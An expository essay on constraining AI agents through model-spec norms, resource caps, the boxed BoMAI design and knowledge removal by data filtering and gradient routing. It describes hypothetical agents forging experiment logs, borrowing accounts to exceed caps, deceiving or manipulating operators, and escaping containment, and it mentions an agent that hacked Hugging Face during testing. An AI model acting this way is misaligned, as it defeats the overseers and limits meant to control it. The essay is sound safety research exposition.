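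The same commenter thought hand-coded solutions had a poor record compared with learning, and preferred to have people reject plans with huge side effects so that the agent would learn to avoid them. Someone warned in reply that a simple system might appear to have learned the idea perfectly because its tests resembled its training. The mistake might go unnoticed until the system was doing something that mattered.

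### Written norms and training

Developers of current language models mostly describe the conduct they want in ordinary language and train the model towards it. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI wants its models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

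The clearest examples concern scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model booking a business trip to London should first propose definite limits, such as $4,000 and 24 hours, and must never exceed them, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user asks the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

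An impact penalty lets the agent have more impact whenever the gain outweighs the penalty, but the fixed $4,000 limit rules out a $4,001 booking however good the flight is. The electrolyte agent would likewise have to stop at 200 samples and ask for more, even if sample 201 looked certain to succeed.

OpenAI's rules on side effects are less absolute. The principle "Control and communicate side effects" used to apply at the root level, which users can't override, but the October revision moved it to the user level, where they can explicitly override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also clarifies the guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change of level. A laboratory head in a hurry could now tell the agent not to worry about side effects, although the Spec would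 still require it to minimize harm.

Two other parts of the revised Spec address problems that impact penalties also face. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a root-level rule that the model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Under this rule, an agent can't excuse a ruined experiment by deciding that the laboratory is probably simulated. The article also notes a new provision that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would cover the program without a penalty.

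The reasoning behind these rules resembles Turner's. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) presented controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty as ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. Turner and colleagues wanted to limit the damage when designers write the wrong reward. In both cases, restraint is useful because someone may have made an undetected error.

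Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. It attributes most foreseeable unsafe behavior to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to act well on good values and knowledge. Anthropic accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it favors them where mistakes would be very serious. But situations often arise that the rules don't cover, so it generally prefers to train good values and explain its reasons.

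The constitution gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. If an authorized person tells Claude to stop an action, Claude should not try to prevent this, even if it is confident the person is wrong. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Claude weighs its priorities together. Safety should generally outweigh helpfulness, but the constitution doesn't specify by how much, so a battery company that uses Claude can't calculate a break-even price the way it could for plans A and B.

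### How a norm differs from a term in the goal

A penalty in a utility function has an exact definition, and a maximizer will use any gap between that definition and what the designer meant. A trained norm can be vaguer and still cover more cases. If a model has learned not to interfere with other people's experiments, and understands that phrase as a chemist would, it should recognize that forging their logs is interference. It could then reject plan C even though nobody had included log entries in a formula.

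The drawback is that a designer has to infer from a trained model's behavior how heavily it weighs the norm against the task, whereas she could read $\lambda$ in the code of an explicit maximizer and work out which plans it favors. The model might also make a different trade-off in situations unlike those in training. Later training may unintentionally weaken the norm if it rewards finished tasks and the graders miss some cases where the model broke a limit.

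Training a model on one norm can affect others, whereas adding a penalty to a utility function leaves its other terms unchanged. Anthropic says that teaching Claude even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of what kind of entity it is. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations. Training Claude to follow the rule even when that doesn't help the person could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, training an agent to refuse sample 201 might teach it to respect limits generally, or to avoid any decision that someone might criticize.

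The examples used to explain a norm therefore matter a great deal. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The airline example has this weakness because inventing a death would be dishonest as well as outside the user's authority, and a model could get it right without having learned anything about scope. A harder case would be an honest, harmless action that would help the user but that nobody authorized.

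Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. OpenAI updated the Spec after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

The airline example suggests an improvement to the electrolyte agent's goal. The agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, so honestly reporting that it found nothing scores no better than a disaster. Suppose the designer makes such a report worth 0.9, and the agent gives one whenever plan A or plan B fails. Plan B's advantage before the penalty then falls from 0.009 to 0.0009, and the break-even penalty rate falls to about 0.000047. The agent still has a reason to try, because plan A is worth 0.999 before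 the penalty and giving up immediately is worth only 0.9. Plan C would still win, but the agent would gain less from ruining the other teams' work.

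## Capping computing, data, time and reach

Even when an honest report of failure is worth 0.9, the electrolyte agent gains a little from every extra bench, processor or day. A resource cap sets a fixed limit on what the agent may use. The company can build this limit into the agent's surroundings, its goal, or both.

### Outside the agent and inside the goal

An outside cap is a physical or administrative barrier. The computing cluster can stop the agent's jobs after 10,000 GPU-hours. A technician can lock 200 numbered vials in a cabinet. The company can load a disk with chemistry papers and give the agent no network connection. These barriers apply whatever the agent wants, but an agent that wants more than they allow has a reason to look for weaknesses in them.

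An inside cap is meant to remove that reason, but whether it does depends on the wording. The result can differ even between requests that a chemist would treat as the same, such as "Find an electrolyte that lasts 1,000 cycles; you have 10,000 GPU-hours" and "Find the best electrolyte you can using at most 10,000 GPU-hours".

Suppose a search with 10,000 GPU-hours has a 0.80 chance of success and a search with 20,000 has a 0.86 chance. The agent could try to borrow a colleague's account, which would work nine times in ten and otherwise leave it where it started. That plan has a success probability of $0.9 \times 0.86 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.854$. An agent told simply to find the electrolyte will try to borrow the account. An agent told to do its best within the budget solves a different problem:

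$$\max_{\pi\,:\,c(\pi)\,\le\,10{,}000} P(\text{success}\mid\pi)$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the computing that plan $\pi$ uses. The cap rules out a plan that uses 20,000 GPU-hours, so the agent gains nothing from the extra hours. The designer doesn't have to guess a penalty weight. The cap also stops the agent from endlessly checking a finished result, since each check uses some of the allowance.

The problem returns if the goal is worded as "using at most the computing in your account", because the agent can comply by getting someone to raise the account's limit. The goal therefore has to contain the number itself. The limit also has to apply to the computing the agent actually uses, including work it hands to other programs, rather than to the meter reading.

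Even a well-worded cap leaves the agent with a reason to defend the resources it already has. If a manager wants 3,000 of the GPU-hours for another project, giving them up lowers the agent's chance of success. The agent may also use more of any resource the designer forgot to limit. If computing is capped but staff time is not, it might ask the chemists to run its calculations on their own machines.

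Penalizing the agent for using resources, instead of capping them, can also fail. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes a hypothetical question-answering AI that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive fast answers. This AI would use few resources on each question, but nothing would limit the number of questions. Capping the resources for one assignment avoids this problem if the agent gets no credit for any other assignment.

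### Working from a fixed body of data

An agent's data must be capped too, because an agent that wants a better answer can always collect more evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested telling an oracle to base its answers on a preloaded body of information, such as a snapshot of the Internet, and to use no more than a fixed number of computational steps. The oracle would then have no reason to build telescopes, laboratories or more computers to answer a question.

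*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines methods of controlling an oracle. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

For the battery search, the request might read: "Using only these papers and 10,000 GPU-hours, rank the 85,500 mixtures by their chance of lasting 1,000 cycles." An agent with this goal has no use for a 201st sample, or for any samples. But its ranking will be less accurate, because the papers probably include few tests of sodium cells that ran for 1,000 cycles. The agent also can't test a doubtful claim, so it can only report that the evidence is weak.

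The designer also has to decide what makes a ranking good. If the agent scores points when its predictions come true, it could gain by making the laboratory's cells fail as predicted. A safer goal is to find the result of a specified calculation on the stored papers, because nothing in the laboratory can change that result. The hard part is then specifying a calculation that gives useful answers.

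The company would do better with a small chemistry library than with a snapshot of the Internet, which would also cover computer security and office politics.

### How a fixed cap loosens

The amount of work an agent can do with 10,000 GPU-hours depends on how efficient its algorithms are. If efficiency triples each year, the agent can do $3^3 = 27$ times as much work with the same GPU-hours after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it can do $6^3 = 216$ times as much.

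Nobody knows the rate precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The table converts these figures into annual rates and adds the rate for image recognition that Aguirre cites. The last column gives the cap that, three years from now, would allow as much work as 10,000 GPU-hours allow today.

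| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | Equivalent cap in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 6 times | 1,700 |
| 2.5 times (image recognition) | 16 times | 640 |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 23 times | 440 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 370 |
| 5.3 times (halving every five months) | 147 times | 68 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 46 |

A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to choose between a cap of 1,700 GPU-hours and one of 68, based only on a single estimate's error bars. Progress in training language models may also be a poor guide to progress in simulating electrolytes.

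The drift is small over one 60-day assignment. A threefold yearly increase comes to about 20% over 60 days, and a sixfold increase to about 34%. The drift matters more if the company copies the same cap into every new contract, or if the agent can improve its own algorithms. Faster chips also loosen the cap, because next year's processor will do more calculations per GPU-hour. The company can correct for faster chips by counting arithmetic operations, but it has no similar unit for better algorithms.

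A cap of 200 samples or 60 days stays fixed, but a better agent will learn more from each sample and a faster one can do more thinking in the time. This is one reason to cap several things at once. *bounded ai might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes limiting an AI's capabilities along several dimensions together, so that the system is weak in whatever abilities would combine with its useful ones to make it an optimizer that nobody could interrupt.

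### An agent that cares about one episode

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) designed an agent with mathematically proven limits. They wanted an alternative to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs every computable explanation of its experience and plans to maximize its reward. AIXI would eventually learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses. It would then take over the world, if it could, to control that key permanently.

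The new agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button that opens the door, but the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

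BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world or acquiring outside resources. This is a much stronger result than a cap on computing could give, because it holds however many resources the agent could get.

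The argument depends on a room that no information can leave. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). They think a large company could afford it.

### The mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its surroundings work. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, each a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards from BoMAI's actions. It gives every model a starting weight, called a prior, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards models that predict well. At the start of each episode, it uses the model with the most weight to work out which actions should earn the most reward in that episode.

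It also has to explore, since the best action may be one it has never tried. For an agent this general, exploring alone would be dangerous. Cohen explained in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post where he invited criticism of the design, that a sufficiently curious agent would try killing everyone just to check whether it earned a bonus. BoMAI instead lets a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, choose the actions for a whole episode. The probability of calling the mentor in episode $i$ is

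$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\, \mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the amount BoMAI expects to learn about the world and the mentor's behavior, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and BoMAI expects to gain 0.4 units of information, it calls the mentor with probability 0.2. When the expected gain has fallen to 0.02, the probability is 0.01.

The first theorem limits how often this happens:

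$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2 \ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} < \infty$$

$\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain BoMAI is at the start. The weights $w(\mu)$ and $w(\pi^h)$ are BoMAI's initial probabilities for the true world-model and the mentor's true way of acting. The proof relies on an agent with finite uncertainty having only a finite amount to learn.

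The theorem doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will ever stop calling on the mentor. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would take about ten of the first 10,000 episodes and would be called occasionally forever. The bound can also be very large. If BoMAI gives the truth an initial weight of one in a trillion, the right-hand side is a trillion times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

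Two further theorems show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate, both for what happens when the mentor acts and for what happens when BoMAI follows its own plans. Together they give the main result on performance:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\ \left(V_i^{\text{BoMAI}} - V_i^{\text{mentor}}\right) \ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{with probability } 1$$

In the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be, apart from shortfalls that shrink towards zero. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI will do vastly better than the mentor, because no human learns everything they could from the available evidence.

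### Why the agent has to economize on memory

The sealed room gives BoMAI no real reason to influence the outside world, but BoMAI acts on what it believes. Suppose it has two world-models, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. As long as nobody tampers with that cell, both models predict every reward correctly, so no amount of ordinary experience will show BoMAI which one is right.

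However, they lead to different behavior. Under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could benefit from tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that eventually changes the cell. If BoMAI believed this model, it would again have goals outside the room, and its belief would fit all the evidence.

The designers respond by favoring world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, it can use only a limited tape. Between episodes it can use an unlimited one, but it can't output observations or rewards then. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events on the limited tape, while a model that ignores the outside world during an episode can wait until the episode ends to work out what happened there.

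The prior weight of a model whose machine has $S$ internal states and $\ell$ cells of limited tape is

$$w \ \propto\ \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, each extra cell halves the weight, and 20 extra cells reduce it to about a millionth. Since the memory-cell model never predicts better than its rival, it can't win that weight back.

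The safety theorem calls a world-model "benign" if the reward it models doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused during the same episode. It then states

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \Pr\left[\,\text{from some episode on, every model BoMAI uses is benign}\,\right] = 1.$$

With a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly end up with no incentive to affect the outside world, though some chance of failure remains for any particular $\beta$.

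Lowering $\beta$ to make BoMAI safer in the limit can also make it much slower to learn, which the theorem doesn't show. The true world-model needs memory too, so a harsher penalty lowers its initial weight $w(\mu)$. This weight is in the denominator of the bound on calls to the mentor, so lowering it raises the bound.

### The assumptions and the test

The performance theorems assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true behavior are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. To be sure of this, the designer has to include something like every computable possibility, which makes the agent impossible to run.

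The safety theorem also depends on the "space requirements" assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. This is plausible, since modeling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modeling the room alone. But the assumption covers every possible accurate model, including ones that no person would recognize as a description of anything.

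Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks and games for testing learning agents. For each of ten environments, they considered the agents that used a neural network and scored above the median, and picked the one whose widest layer was smallest. They used that layer's width as a proxy for memory, and the number of values needed to describe the environment as a proxy for its size.

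Larger environments generally needed wider networks. A pendulum with three values needed a width of 8, a lunar lander with eight values needed 64, and a two-legged walker with 24 values needed 400. But a harder course for the same walker, also with 24 values, needed 1,600, so the difficulty of the task matters as well as the size of the environment.

This is weak support, and the paper claims only that the assumption can be tested. The assumption is about simulating an environment, but most of these networks choose actions without simulating theirs. The comparison is also between unrelated games. A closer test would add a surrounding world to one environment and measure how much more memory an accurate model needs. The paper names this as the next step and reports that the researchers hadn't found existing data for it.

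### Before the guarantee applies

The safety theorem applies from some episode onward but does not specify which one. Cohen wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he suspected the agent was unambitious for its whole lifetime, but that he had put "asymptotically" in the title because he had shown only the asymptotic result.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give an informal argument for the early period in a conference version of their work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI should learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor can reinforce this lesson. It never sees the outside world directly, so it should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans involving it. If it learns about the door first, it will have no motive to pursue such plans once it can make them. This seems reasonable, but it describes a likely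 order of events without proving that they will happen in that order.

Critics of the forum post found ways the order might fail. Wei Dai, who won the largest of Cohen's prizes for comments, pointed out that the shortest program for predicting a human operator might be a simulated world containing intelligent aliens. The aliens could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then change a prediction to serve their own ends. Each trick would reduce their model's weight, so they could do it only a limited number of times. That is enough to satisfy a theorem about long-run behavior, but a single success might be a disaster.

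In a related exchange about how the prior would behave before the limit, Cohen put the chance that such a model would dominate at perhaps one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes. At the time, the design's prior penalized computing time. He later replaced it with the penalty on memory, so the space requirements assumption now has to rule out the aliens.

Another commenter doubted that the room contributed much to BoMAI's safety. In this view, BoMAI is safe because it can easily get full reward by manipulating the operator. If the company sends in an operator who is very hard to manipulate, escaping through some overlooked physical channel may become easier than manipulation. Cohen replied that the safety comes from BoMAI's lack of goals outside the room, which depends on the room being secure. He agreed that an insecure room would make the setup unsafe, so the safety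 proof holds only if the room is physically secure.

No one can build BoMAI yet. The paper calls it "wildly intractable" but compares it to minimax, a method for playing perfect chess that is far too slow to use and still helped researchers think about practical programs. Any usable version would replace the exact calculations with approximations. Cohen accepted that each approximation would need checking, because it might introduce hidden goal-seeking processes that the exact version excludes. He also agreed with a commenter, cousin_it, that nothing in the design prevents BoMAI from simulating people who suffer.

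### What such an agent could do

BoMAI can earn reward only for work that the operator can judge before leaving the room. Christiano objected that this rewards answers that look good to a human, which may not actually be good. He thought anyone who relied on such advice would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

The reward rule can also distort answers directly. Wei Dai asked what BoMAI would say if an operator described some symptoms and wanted to know whether they needed emergency treatment. If BoMAI correctly said yes, the operator would leave and BoMAI would get no reward for the rest of the episode, so it would say no. Cohen agreed that the designer could fix this by having the operator give a single reward that ends the episode, but the example shows that a time limit can create a new incentive.

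Cohen and colleagues argue that deception of this kind gives people a chance to recover. If a proposal proves faulty, the operators can go back, ask for the best argument against the next one, and become better judges. They suggest two variants that might speed this up. In one, two agents debate in front of the operator inside the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, BoMAI's score depends on how well the operator then predicts some event. If the operator gives the event a probability of $q$, BoMAI scores $\log q$ when the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ when it doesn't. When the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores about 0.47 higher than a forecast of 0.5.

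They also consider whether BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it full reward. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Wei Dai worried more about unintended harm. BoMAI might win high rewards by persuading the operator of a mistaken view of the world. The box stops signals while the door is shut, but the operator will still remember that view after leaving and might spread it.

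### Caps for the electrolyte agent

The battery company can't use BoMAI as it stands, even if somebody finds a way to run it. A full test takes most of the 60 days, so rewarding measured cycle life would require the operator to stay in the sealed room for two months. With shorter episodes, the operator could only reward a proposal for being convincing. Cohen mentions automatic tasks, such as synthesizing a protein that the agent describes and rewarding the agent according to a measurement. A machine in the room could make small cells and test them for an hour, but such a short test would reveal little about the thousandth cycle. The chemical equipment would also make the room harder to seal.

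The company can still borrow the idea of short episodes. It could divide the work into 60 days, each with 166 GPU-hours and three samples, leaving 20 samples for the chemists' repeats. Each evening a chemist would score that day's work, and the agent's only goal would be that score. Such an agent has no reason to save computing for next week or to keep running after tomorrow.

But it also has no reason to start a test that finishes on day 59, even though long tests have to start early. To encourage such tests, the chemist would have to reward a well-chosen one on the day it begins, based on her opinion of the test instead of its result. The laboratory also isn't sealed, so the agent could write to the chemist's manager or alter the records she uses for scoring and benefit that same evening, and a fast enough agent could do a good deal of damage in a day.

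The company would therefore still want a separate cap on each resource.

| Resource | Cap outside the agent | Wording in the goal | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | The cluster stops all jobs after a fixed number of operations | Best result within that number, counting every program the agent starts | Better algorithms do more with each operation |
| Samples | A technician hands out 200 numbered vials | Best result from at most 200 samples | The agent may seek other teams' samples if the count misses them |
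| Time | Access ends on day 60 | Report the best result so far on day 60 | The agent may rush tests or resist an early stop |
| Data | A disk of selected papers, plus the agent's own test results | Use only these sources | The agent may infer more than its designers expect |
| Reach | No network; commands go only to listed instruments | Act only through these instruments | Staff carry out what the agent recommends |

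The goal should refer to the best result, never to success alone. If no mixture passes, an agent with this goal can hand over its strongest candidate on day 60 with an honest estimate of how long it will last.

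## Restricting the agent to a domain of knowledge

A disk of selected papers limits what the electrolyte agent can read during its 60 days, but the agent keeps whatever knowledge it started with. If the company builds it from a general language model, that may include a working knowledge of computer security, employment law and office politics. A domain restriction is supposed to leave the agent competent only in electrochemistry and the few other fields on the designer's list.

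### Cars and planes

The main obstacle to restricting an agent to one domain is that ability in a particular field often comes from more general abilities, not a separate module. Yudkowsky illustrated this on Arbital with cars and planes. A system that can repair a car understands friction, fuel and metal fatigue, and can work out which fault to look for first. Nearly all of this applies to planes. Weakening these shared abilities makes the system worse at both, but if designers leave them alone, the system lacks only the facts peculiar to planes, which it could get from a manual.

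Chemistry has the same problem. The knowledge that tells the agent which solvents react with sodium also tells it which mixtures will catch fire.

Yudkowsky doesn't rule out such limits, but he thinks designers need to understand a system's inner processes well before they can know which abilities are naturally separable.

### Drexler's empty learner

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed designing AI systems so that their parts can be separated. He assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems rapidly, that nobody understands their contents, that companies will use them anyway, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He also assumes that developers reach this point before any AI is dangerous as an agent, or can return to an earlier, harmless version and redo the work.

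Drexler's central idea is to separate the capacity to learn from the knowledge learned. An infant can learn any language but starts without any words. Vocabulary is bulky and easy to teach, but impossible to guess, since a learner can't work out from a general talent for languages whether the dictionary should be in English or Klingon. Drexler says much the same about most of biology, and about chemical facts that depend on quantities such as the mass of the electron. The procedure has five steps.

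1. Developers have an AI rewrite an AI as the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how much information it takes to specify something. The tests allow for teaching, so stored facts take up space without improving the result, and the rewriting tends to drop them.
2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner how to learn, and then give each copy a checked curriculum in one specialty. Drexler calls this control of inputs "knowledge metering".
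3. They distil each specialist again to remove whatever its tasks don't need. This can include the ability to learn anything more.
4. They start every task from the same saved state, so the specialist carries nothing over from earlier tasks.
5. They connect the specialists through fixed interfaces that accept and return only certain kinds of content, such as equations or engineering specifications.

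Restricting an agent's knowledge avoids the problem of cars and planes by controlling what the agent is given to learn from while leaving its general ability intact. A learner that has never received any facts about planes cannot apply its ability to them, unless it can infer those facts from what it has received. Drexler accepts that it is sometimes very hard to judge how much a learner could infer.

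Drexler expects distillation to remove plans as well as facts, because a specific plan for acting on the world has to contain details about the world. A scheming AI might hide a plan inside structures that the tasks require. He replies that the rewriting process could replace those structures with new, compact ones that do the same job, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated part to throw it away. This works only if the AI doing the rewriting is trustworthy, so he needs the assumption about a harmless earlier version.

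### A design office made of specialists

Drexler's appendix applies the method to engineering. The user talks to a "chat-and-sketch-bot" that can interpret her language and the diagrams of her field. It passes tables and annotated drawings to a specification generator, which turns them into a formal physical description. Design generators propose solutions, and design evaluators test them using a simulation server. A curator stores good new designs in a catalogue that the generators can search. Another component translates the results into a form the user can understand.

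At the battery company, a chemist would type a request for a sodium cell that lasts 1,000 cycles. The specification generator would produce voltage limits, a temperature range and a required capacity after the last cycle. The generators would pick mixtures from the list of 85,500, and the evaluators would rank them.

The component that chooses mixtures receives no English text and cannot write any. The chat component can write persuasively, but it takes no part in the engineering. So no single component both has a goal that sample 201 would serve and can persuade someone to provide it. The catalogue also stores the system's memory as separate records, which the chemists could inspect more easily than changes inside a network.

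Combining specialists can restore the abilities that separating them removed. Drexler says his techniques can't ensure safety, because people could combine safe components into a system with unconstrained abilities. He also describes circuit design and strategic planning as parts of one continuum of reasoning from ends to means. The form of the specification therefore matters a lot. A generator given a physical description of a cell will search for a cell, but one told to "get a pass from the laboratory's software" could benefit from studying the software.

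### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

Some narrow tasks require broad knowledge. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of machine translation. To translate novels, contracts and jokes well, a system has to know something about marriage, courts and politics. Its task is still narrow, since it takes text in one language and returns it in another, and knowing about elections doesn't give it a reason to influence them.

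A designer may therefore not need to remove knowledge of every dangerous subject, provided the task stays bounded. But the knowledge is still there if the task changes. Someone could connect the translator's network to a mailbox and give it a goal, and it could then use what it learned about how people behave to pursue that goal. Removing the knowledge would protect against this, and researchers have been testing how well they can do so with language models.

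### Filtering documents

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The simplest way to keep the model from learning about a subject is to delete the text about it before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 550 billion tokens. Another model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and their strong filter deleted any document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

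A milder version of the filter sent documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, which restored some of them, so the filter deleted only about 5% of the data in that stage. Even when the researchers used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

They used harmless questions about related biology to measure what was lost, and four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading to measure what was kept.

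| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong, then milder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, filtering reduced its score on the biology questions to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice scores stayed higher, but they may partly reflect skill at taking tests, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the exam. The researchers had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, though some clues may have remained.

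The general scores barely fell. However, the unfiltered model knew only a modest amount of this biology, so the experiment doesn't show how much a far more capable model would lose. It also can't show a trend with scale, because all the models were the same size.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these false versions to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the tests.

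### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is crude, because a useful page may contain only a sentence or two about the unwanted subject. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages.

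In one version, the model still received the medical tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to identify the medical ones, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security.

The researchers expressed the loss as wasted computing. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The figure of 7,000 may be imprecise, because that little computing would train a model of only about 20 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the main series, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line. The difference between the two methods is still very large.

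Both kinds of filtering reduced the largest models' scores on two medical exams to around chance. The token-filtered models' free-form answers to health questions were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology, which borders on medicine, but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

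The effect of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They also deliberately flipped some labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it also removes more useful text.

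Token filtering unexpectedly helped when the researchers trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can learn to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. An electrolyte agent with this ability could recognize a question outside its field and pass it to a chemist. It might not know which field the question belonged to, since the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

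### Putting a subject in removable parts

Filtering produces one model for each list of subjects, so a company that wants a battery agent and a medical agent has to pay for two training runs. Knowledge localization is an attempt to avoid this. Developers train a single model on everything but steer each sensitive subject into a part of the model that they can delete.

Training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these adjustments so that training on text about a chosen subject mainly changes a designated region of the network. The developers delete that region after training.

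The method can localize knowledge from text that nobody has labelled. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers steered learning about the word "California" to one position in the network's internal activity. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position without being steered there, an effect the researchers call absorption. This may give localization an advantage over filtering. If a filter misses an unlabelled document, the whole model learns from it, whereas a localized network may store most of what it learns from that document in the part that will be deleted.

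They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, treating forests and trees as the unwanted subject. When only some of the stories about forests and trees had labels, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter version to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. If $\theta_{\text{bio}}$ stands for these reserved parameters and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ for all the others, the rule for a labelled biology article is

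$$\nabla_{\theta_{\text{rest}}} = 0,$$

which means the article changes only the reserved parameters. Setting $\theta_{\text{bio}}$ to zero after training then removes what they store.

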